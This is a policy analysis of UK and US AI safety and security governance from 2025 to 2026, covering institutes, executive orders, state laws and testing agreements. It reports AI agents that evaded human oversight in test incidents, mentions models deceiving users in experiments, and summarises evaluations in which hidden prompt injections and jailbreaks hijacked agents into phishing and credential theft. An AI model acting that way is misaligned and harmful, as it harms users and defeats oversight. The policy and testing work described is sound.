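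All of these incidents began in testing or development environments, and none was a disaster. Researchers had sometimes deliberately weakened the safeguards, and the institute had deliberately given its own agents internet access. After detecting its incident, the institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. An incident that staff could halt is not loss of control in the strict sense, but it is much closer to it than the laboratory evidence available when Kyle wrote his letter.

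Narayan treated the incidents as a security problem. He proposed to look at cyber standards and a forthcoming statutory code, and never used the words "loss of control". But five weeks later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore changes to a cyber bill to deal with "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The government also began planning how to respond to a major incident involving agents, which could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

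On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a warning to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer. The next day, Burnham read parts of their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) to senior MPs in answer to a question from Liam Byrne MP, who published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed that AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise it if nothing changed, but stressed how unsure they were.

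Burnham told the MPs that humans had to remain in control of the technology, and proposed four principles for talks with other countries:

- People must be able to control AI at every level, notice when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
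- Governments should aim for the greatest benefit from AI while reducing the risks.

The Prime Minister's Office called human control the "core principle". Kyle's critics had feared that a security body would neglect accidents and autonomous systems, but within two years the institute was warning the prime minister about them more directly than Kyle did in anything he wrote in 2025.

The security label may also have helped to fund the work, because defence money is easier to find for runaway agents once ministers agree that they are a security matter. The government committed £115 million through its Defence Investment Plan to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a state capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents.

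Narayan's own statement, though, shows a weakness in this approach. The organisations affected by the agents had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions, so the usual remedy of strengthening the target's defences would not have been enough. Narayan argued that better controls and monitoring around the agents would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which in practice means relying on the developers who run the agents. Research on how to do this is called AI control and alignment, where alignment means getting models to do what people intend. Narayan said the institute's role includes working with developers on alignment before they release a model. The government can pay for such research, but it cannot yet require a developer to use the results.

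### Who deals with bias now?

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the cut on the day of the announcement. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) that the government might leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", despite having promised to tackle them through the AI Safety Institute. He mentioned scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* carried a longer version of his statement, in which he accepted that national security was an essential duty of government but said that somebody also had to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

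There is a case for the government's decision to take bias out of the institute's work. Scandals of this kind usually arise from how an agency uses a particular system, which a laboratory that tests frontier models before release would rarely see. Equality regulators and the courts are better placed to deal with them. But the same press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services, which weakens this defence. The government was considering a frontier model for the offices where bias does most harm while telling its own testers not to examine bias.

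Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact was more concerned about the data that companies use to train models. He said that if the government gave up on that question, it risked leaving the decision to the most powerful internet platforms. The institute's founding paper had suggested developing techniques to analyse training data for bias.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected more to the partnership with the defence laboratory than to what the government had dropped. In her statement for the group, Khlaaf took the partnership as a sign that ministers were preparing to use frontier models in defence. She argued that such models have cyber vulnerabilities and that an adversary could extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate these risks, but wanted evaluators independent of industry partnerships.

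Kyle partly answered her in his letter. He described the laboratory's task as helping to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning knowledge that could serve both research and weapons. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent is a different job from certifying it for military use. He had no answer on independence. The institute gets access to unreleased models from the companies it evaluates, and would have found it hard to work without their cooperation.

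The government did not at first answer Meyer's question about who would monitor bias. Kyle then named two efforts in his own department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of ways to deal with bias and discrimination, and the work on AI assurance concerns the methods organisations use to check that their AI systems are trustworthy. Kyle did not say that either would test frontier models for bias.

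That answer is now out of date because the department no longer exists. In 2026 the government split the department's responsibilities among the Cabinet Office, a new business and science department, and the culture department, according to the UK government's page on the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The institute and AI strategy both moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. This brought the institute closer to the prime minister. Neither page mentions who inherited the work on bias.

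In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, described the result in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee credited the government with important steps on some risks, especially those to national security, but called the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but none coordinates the others. The committee heard evidence about systems that profile prisoners and disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that single out workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often cannot identify the systems' faults. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

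This does not prove that the renaming harmed anyone. The gaps in the law predate it, and the institute could not have ordered a prison to stop using a profiling tool. But it could have told regulators whether the general models behind such tools treat people differently by race or sex, and Kyle did not assign that job to anyone else.

### Testing by invitation, and the bill that never came

The institute had no legal powers before its name changed, and it still needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this voluntary arrangement has been under threat, but they judge the institute highly effective. It has brought technical experts into government at salaries below private-sector levels, and safety organisations elsewhere have adopted its testing tools.

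The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the arrangement in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises the institute's work as "invaluable" but finds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The lack of guaranteed action is probably the most serious problem. If the institute found a dangerous ability the day before a release and the company disagreed, the institute could do little more than complain. The report lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or to halt its deployment.

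Ritchie and colleagues recount that the Labour government had promised rules for the most powerful models. By the autumn of 2026 it had still not delivered them. Narayan told Byrne's committee in a letter of 23 September 2026 that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

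In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and ministers tried a different approach by proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets cyber duties for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. According to a comment piece by Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That would let the government require at least some of the institute's testing that companies now agree to voluntarily. The committee published its report about a month after the proposal and still counted the lack of such powers as a gap.

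A dedicated AI law looks further away. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek common international safeguards first, through its 2027 G20 presidency. Five days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

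Reynolds's concern is reasonable, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and a firm that dislikes British rules could release its products in Britain late or not at all. The institute could also lose its early access to new models, which gives the government much of what it knows about them. But a firm would have the same reason to resist inspection under a cyber law as under an AI law, and the government is seeking powers of that kind anyway. Ministers seem to object more to passing a law labelled as AI regulation than to having legal powers over AI companies.

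### Coverage in late 2026

| Risk | Does the government name it? | Which body deals with it? | What duty or power applies? | Does the work go on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes, more prominently than in 2023 | The institute, with defence, police and cyber bodies | No duty on developers to submit models for testing; a power to inspect and test proposed | Yes, with published results on cyber abilities |
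| Loss of control | Missing on 14 February 2025, back ten days later, prominent by late 2026 | The institute, with the National Cyber Security Centre on incidents | As for misuse | Yes, including a published investigation of the institute's own incident |
| Social harms | Ministers name bias mainly to say that the institute does not focus on it | Several regulators, with nobody coordinating them | General law, with gaps | The institute studies persuasion; work on bias has no clear home |

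If Parliament passes the new clause, the difference between these rows will grow. A cyber security bill can cover a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital and, with some stretching, an AI agent that attacks one by itself. It would not obviously cover a hospital system that gives some patients worse care because of their race. Ministers could write a separate law for that, as the human rights committee asked. But Burnham's four principles do not mention discrimination, and his government wants an international agreement before it writes any dedicated AI law.

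## The United States in 2025: a revoked order, a renamed institute and a new action plan

Unlike Britain, the United States had a binding AI safety duty for about a year. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their largest training runs and hand over the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This is the clearest case of a government removing a legal duty rather than only changing its wording, though the duty was smaller and less settled than its admirers and critics suggested.

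### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Its opening paragraph listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost jobs as well as risks to national security, and one of its eight guiding principles was about civil rights.

The part that bound companies depended on a definition. In the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text, a "dual-use foundation model" is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

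- helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation"

The third example put loss of control into a federal legal definition, alongside weapons. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

Any company developing such a model, or planning to, had to tell the government about its training activities, who held the model's weights, and how it protected both from attack. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the AI Safety Institute, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related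 to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and the possibility of a model copying itself.

Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order also set an interim threshold in computing power. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or elementary calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that minimum, running at full speed, would reach the main threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so training would take longer.

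Biden's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess the industrial base for national defence. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it therefore based its case largely on defence. It said officials needed to know whether military suppliers could rely on these models, whether enemies could disable them, and whether foreign adversaries or terrorists could use them to develop weapons. It also wrote that unreliable models might cause "dangerous accidents". The main binding safety duty in American AI policy therefore already rested on a security law and a mostly military argument well before the institute was renamed.

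The duty was only to inform, and it gave the government no power to test a model itself or to stop a release. In *The AI Executive Order*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expected a debate over whether a president could compel such disclosures by executive order at all.

### What the revocation ended

The Biden administration had started to enforce the duty. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), issued three months after the order, announced that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information". Commerce had sent them a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly and giving developers 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), refers to a "pilot survey" earlier in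 the year, a much more modest description than the White House's.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the 10²⁶ threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It put the burden of the new rule at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, roughly the working time of two or three people, so the rule is unlikely to have seriously slowed innovation. Because so few models, if any, exceeded the threshold, the government had probably learned little about finished models by the time the duty ended. The rule would have been more useful later, because Commerce expected more companies to cross the threshold as models grew.

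The reporting rule was never finished. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule. The Federal Register reproduces the revocation in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

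The revocation did not automatically undo the actions agencies had taken under the order. On 23 January Trump told his advisers to review all of them and identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". The law firm Hunton wrote in *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (National Law Review, 2025) that it was not yet clear which actions agencies would have to stop.

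| Measure under the order | Progress by January 2025 | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | One mandatory survey; quarterly rule proposed | Duty ended |
| Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers' large training runs | Rule proposed | Order to write the rule ended |
| Yearly assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure | First round complete | No order to repeat them |
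| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | A condition for federally funded research, relying on suppliers' own attestations | Action Plan recommended stricter enforcement |
| Testing of models for national security risks | Joint taskforce at work | Continued and grew |

The taskforce in the last row is the best example of work that continued after the president and the institute's name changed. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes its launch in November 2024, under a national security memorandum that Biden's order had called for. The institute chaired the taskforce, whose members included the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. They planned joint tests for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

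Commerce also kept the legal power to require the reports, which it holds under the Defense Production Act through an older executive order. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 ended the instruction to use that power, and with it the companies' obligation to report, but did not repeal the act. A later president could therefore order another survey without going to Congress.

Finished rules were harder to drop than the reporting rule, which Commerce had not completed. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide controls on exports of advanced chips. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule was still legally in effect, and a congressional watchdog had decided that the announcement should have been submitted to Congress as a new rule.

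### Lutnick's statement, line by line

The AI Safety Institute kept its name for four and a half months after the order was revoked. Congress had not established the institute in law, so Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could remake it with a press release. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

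Lutnick began by complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never regulated anyone. It tested models by agreement with their developers and published voluntary guidance. If Lutnick had a real limit on companies in mind, it was more likely Biden's reporting duty, which Trump had already ended. In the next sentence he promised that commercial AI would remain "secure to our national security standards", so he still accepted national security as a standard but objected to how his predecessors had used it.

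He then gave the center six tasks. The first is to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. The institute already did similar work, but "security" is now the only stated aim.

The center's second task was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These three examples cover most of the existing misuse testing. They omit nuclear and radiological weapons, which the taskforce was already studying, but "such as" allows for their inclusion.

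"Demonstrable" is harder to interpret. It could mean that testers should work on dangers they can measure, or that they should leave out dangers that have not happened yet. Loss of control would qualify under the first reading, since researchers had already shown models deceiving their users in experiments, but not under the second. A cautious official who wanted to keep the center's funding would probably choose the second reading.

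The third and fourth tasks were the main additions. The center would compare American and adversary systems, track how widely people adopt foreign AI, and assess "the state of international AI competition". It would also look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Some of this is market intelligence and has little to do with preventing harm. But the search for "covert, malicious behavior" is close to research on loss of control. Lutnick asked the center to find out whether a Chinese developer has trained a model to sabotage its users. Many of the same methods are needed to find out whether an American model has learned to deceive its own developer, which he did not mention.

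The fifth task, cooperation with the defence and intelligence agencies, continued the taskforce's work. For the sixth, Lutnick told the center to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task with no obvious place in a testing laboratory. Other countries' institutes might reasonably wonder whether the center's findings reflected science or trade policy.

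He left out bias, discrimination, misinformation and privacy, and did not mention systems that escape human control. A week later, NIST's acting director shortened the description of the center's role further in slides for an advisory committee. *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025) still described the center as industry's main point of contact in government but named no risks.

### The AI Action Plan

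The administration's combative AI Action Plan came out seven weeks after Lutnick's statement. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reproduces the plan's introduction with comments from its researchers in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The introduction compares AI to the space race and quotes Vance's Paris speech on the dangers of regulation. It also promises to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which Vance's speech gave no reason to expect.

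The recommendations in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) cover more technical safety research than its tone suggests. The plan describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and says developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It calls for a research programme led by the military research agency DARPA with the US center and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within set limits even when its behaviour cannot be trusted) and adversarial robustness (making models harder to trick).

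All three are central to research on loss of control, but the plan's stated reason for them is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and "other applications where lives are at stake". An engineer who wants to stop an AI agent from deceiving its operators and a general who wants a dependable targeting system could both support the programme. They would disagree about a system that follows its instructions well in every test but might not later, and the plan gives no guidance on that case.

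The plan also covers unintended failures. NIST and the center were to help cyber incident response teams prepare for AI system failures, so that these would disrupt critical services as little as possible. Such failures can happen without an attacker, so this part of the plan is safety policy by the older definition.

The plan goes further on misuse than Lutnick did. It names chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and cyberattacks, and calls for the center to lead tests of frontier models with their developers. Its rationale is that American models are ahead, so the dangers found in them are a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

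The biosecurity section of Trump's plan is stricter than Biden's order, which Trump had denounced. Both aimed to stop people from ordering the DNA of dangerous pathogens from commercial suppliers. Biden's order directed agencies to require the researchers they funded to buy from suppliers that screened orders, but a supplier's or manufacturer's own attestation could be enough. Trump's plan recommended the same condition for all federally funded institutions, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and added a system for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers.

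The plan moved in the opposite direction on social harms. It directed NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. Deleting the other references would not remove a legal duty, because the framework is voluntary. But it would remove advice that companies and agencies use when they decide what to check, and it would discourage officials from addressing those topics.

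The instruction does not mention bias or discrimination, but the plan gives "bias" a different meaning. Biden had used the word for systems that treat people unfairly in hiring, housing or health care. The plan would have the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", meaning political slant. Caleb Withers of CNAS thought this would be hard to apply, because a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone choosing it. A model could also pass a test for political neutrality and still rank job applicants by race.

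The plan still addressed two social harms. It supported a new law against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and it proposed a federal research hub to study AI's effects on jobs, with retraining for people who lose theirs. But it also called for a review of the consumer protection agency's past AI investigations and orders, to remove any that "unduly burden" innovation.

Reactions to the plan varied by section. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) found six areas in which it would increase oversight or reduce risk, but warned that the parts on state laws and "objective" models would deepen partisan divisions. That is a fair assessment of the text, but the plan only made recommendations. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) describes them as nonbinding policy goals. The sections on testing and control required nothing of developers, whereas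 Biden's order had required companies to hand over test results.

### What the center did in 2025

The center had to take on its new tasks with few resources. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, much less than Britain was spending. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, and its staff did not join the American delegation in Paris. The Action Plan, which could not itself provide funding, gave the center a part in more than a dozen recommended actions and asked agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

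The center's most prominent publication that year was an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released at the end of September. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks measured ability in areas such as software engineering and cyber tasks, and others measured security and censorship.

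The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test of ability. In one set of security tests, evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to obey these instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

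These are useful findings, and a safety institute could have published most of them. The last result also shows that the center still studied misinformation, in this case from Beijing.

The presentation was less neutral than the tests, as Lutnick used the results to argue that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Comparing DeepSeek with American models was a sensible way to show how weak its safeguards were, but it could not show whether American safeguards were good enough. A well-known jailbreak that works 8% of the time might still matter a great deal if the request is for help with a pathogen.

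The center handled American companies' weaknesses more discreetly. The institute had signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the testing continued under the new name. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined them with a hijacking attack could take control of the systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that the American and British institutes had repeatedly attacked the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic restructured the filters because of one of the weaknesses they found.

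Both accounts came from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in showing that the faults were fixed. Still, the details are specific and show that government testers were finding real faults and helping to fix them after the renaming. There is also good reason to report flaws privately, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But the public received a detailed ranking of Chinese failures and only a few selected examples of American ones.

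All of this work concerned people who attack or misuse AI systems, or states that build propaganda into them, and did not test whether a model would act against its operators when nobody was attacking it. Under Biden's order, the government would at least have received companies' own results on self-replication.

### The states keep the word "catastrophic"

California adopted a reporting requirement for AI developers as the federal government dropped its own. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The act uses the same computing threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

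The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behaviour:

- giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
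- evading the control of its developer or user

The last of these closely resembles the third example in Biden's definition. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

This replaces only part of the federal duty. California does not receive the full results of red-team tests, and a state emergency office has less expertise in nuclear or biological weapons than the federal agencies. The law is stronger in other respects. It carries penalties, protects employees who report dangers, and lets outsiders read the frameworks. Because the legislature passed it, a new governor cannot revoke it by executive order.

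The Action Plan had already threatened such laws indirectly by advising agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, though it also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws". Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw this as an attempt to achieve by other means the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress had just refused.

In December 2025 Trump went further with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which opens by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance". The order set up a taskforce in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. It singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism, which Trump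 argued could force models to give false answers.

According to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, the order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. Trump had ended a federal reporting duty, overseen by a different agency, eleven months earlier. The new standard had a different purpose, because a weak national standard could displace California's stronger one. It was unclear whether the commission, which regulates telephones and broadcasting, had any authority over AI models.

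None of this changed the law in 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and the commission did not have to begin until 90 days after Commerce published its list. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, about a week after Trump's order. She and legislators had agreed to bring it close to California's law, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

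### Coverage at the end of 2025

| Risk | Does the government name it? | Which body deals with it? | What duty or power applies? | Does the work go on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes, in Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan | The US center, with defence, energy and intelligence agencies | Federal reporting duty ended; California's law in force from January 2026 | Yes, with detailed results for Chinese models and a few for American ones |
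| Loss of control | Not by name, though the plan covers control research and "unforeseen risks"; California names it | DARPA and the US center for research; nobody for testing | As for misuse | A research programme recommended; no federal tests published |
| Social harms | Sexual deepfakes and job losses, yes; discrimination, mostly as a complaint about state laws | Existing regulators and courts | General civil rights and consumer law; state laws under federal attack | The center tests for Chinese propaganda; federal guidance on other social harms is shrinking |

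Revoking Biden's reporting duty weakened oversight of loss of control more than oversight of misuse, although the duty had covered both equally. Companies no longer had to report tests for biological weapons, but they still shared their models with a center that looked for such dangers. The center had no comparable instruction to look for self-replication or deception, and companies could decide for themselves whether to tell the government anything about either.

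The federal government now relied on companies' voluntary cooperation to address AI misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to cooperate, including free expert help with security and good relations with an administration that buys AI. A developer that saw less benefit could decline, and after January 2025 no federal reporting order required it to disclose its own test results.

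## The United States in 2026: testing before release returns under the names of security and superintelligence

The Trump administration dropped safety language during 2025 and ended a federal reporting duty, but government testers kept working under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 the US center signed agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported more than 40 evaluations in total. Four weeks later President Trump signed an executive order on testing the most capable models before release. By October he had also signed an accord with the heads of AI companies and set up a task force that told the companies to report rogue behaviour by their models.

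The center could test most of the leading American models through the five participating developers, but Meta did not take part. Its access still depended on each company's goodwill. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 40 evaluations were thorough investigations and how many were routine checks.

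### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May in the Oval Office, with technology executives present. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text, Newsday reported, and told reporters that he would not do anything to "get in the way" of the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a revised version without a ceremony.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the May draft as nearly identical to the order Trump signed. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences. One is that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with outside partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. That is much closer to the 14 days some industry officials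 had pushed for than to the draft's 90.

Trump's other change was to add the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The US center is part of the Commerce Department, so under the May draft the secretary responsible for the government's main model testers would have had no formal say. The signed order still does not mention the center.

In the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to build a process that works roughly like this:

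1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
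4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

All of this is voluntary for developers. Trump added a clause under which nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model, so a developer that ignores the label "covered frontier model" faces no legal consequence. Even if the NSA concluded that a model was very good at hacking into power stations, the company could release it the next day.

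The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company could comply by giving the government access to its model for only a few hours. But the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does, so testers could in practice have longer to look for problems before criminals can use it. The Congressional Research Service warns that reviewers may still run out of time and that major developers may decline to take part.

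Early access for partners is probably the most useful part of the scheme. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs a hospital, the hospital should look for them before anyone else has the model. Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with volunteers from industry, to confirm newly found flaws and help distribute the patches. He wanted agencies to make cyber tools, including some covered models, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are the organisations least likely to have staff who can use them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

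Measuring a dangerous ability directly makes more sense than relying on computing power, as President Biden's 2023 order did in the interim, because a well-designed model can be dangerous without being unusually large. There are also good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If the government published the tests, developers could train their models to pass or fail them, and attackers would learn what the NSA considers difficult. But secrecy prevents anyone outside government from checking whether the NSA has set the threshold correctly. If it were too high for any model to reach, the public could not tell that the process was failing.

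### What a cyber benchmark misses

Biden's order listed three dangerous abilities: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and evading human control. Trump's definition of a covered frontier model keeps only cyberattacks, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

This gap may be narrower than it looks. The most capable general models tend to be strong in several fields, so a model that crosses the cyber threshold will often raise biological concerns too. The US center was also still under instruction from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, given in 2025, to test for biological and chemical risks. But the June order set deadlines and provided the NSA's expertise only for cyber testing.

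The gap is wider for loss of control, because that risk depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A cyber benchmark tests whether a model can break into a computer when asked. Testers need different experiments to find out whether it will do so unasked, for instance because that is the quickest way to finish a task, and the order does not call for any. The order does tell the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, but that assumes a person used the AI to do it.

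The order does not cover social harms or use the word "safety". The Congressional Research Service sees "an apparent shift" from AI safety under Biden, such as building in alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The direction is right, but the contrast is slightly overstated. Biden's reporting duty already rested on a defence law, and Trump's order focuses at least as much on attacks that use AI as on attacks against it. The Service itself notes that some tasks in the two orders are similar.

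Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, known as NSPM-11. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), these agencies must make sure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable". The word "controllable" comes close to naming loss of control. But the requirement applies only to the government's own national security systems, so if a bank used the same model, the memorandum would not require anyone to check whether the bank could control it.

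Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the order and the memorandum as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which AI companies faced relatively few constraints. The Congressional Research Service sees more continuity, since the administration still relied mainly on voluntary tests and partnerships. Both descriptions fit, because the administration had become more worried about what new models could do to computer networks, but the order gave it no new power over the companies that build them.

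### A private framework and a suspended model

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details. By 10 September the administration had not published the framework.

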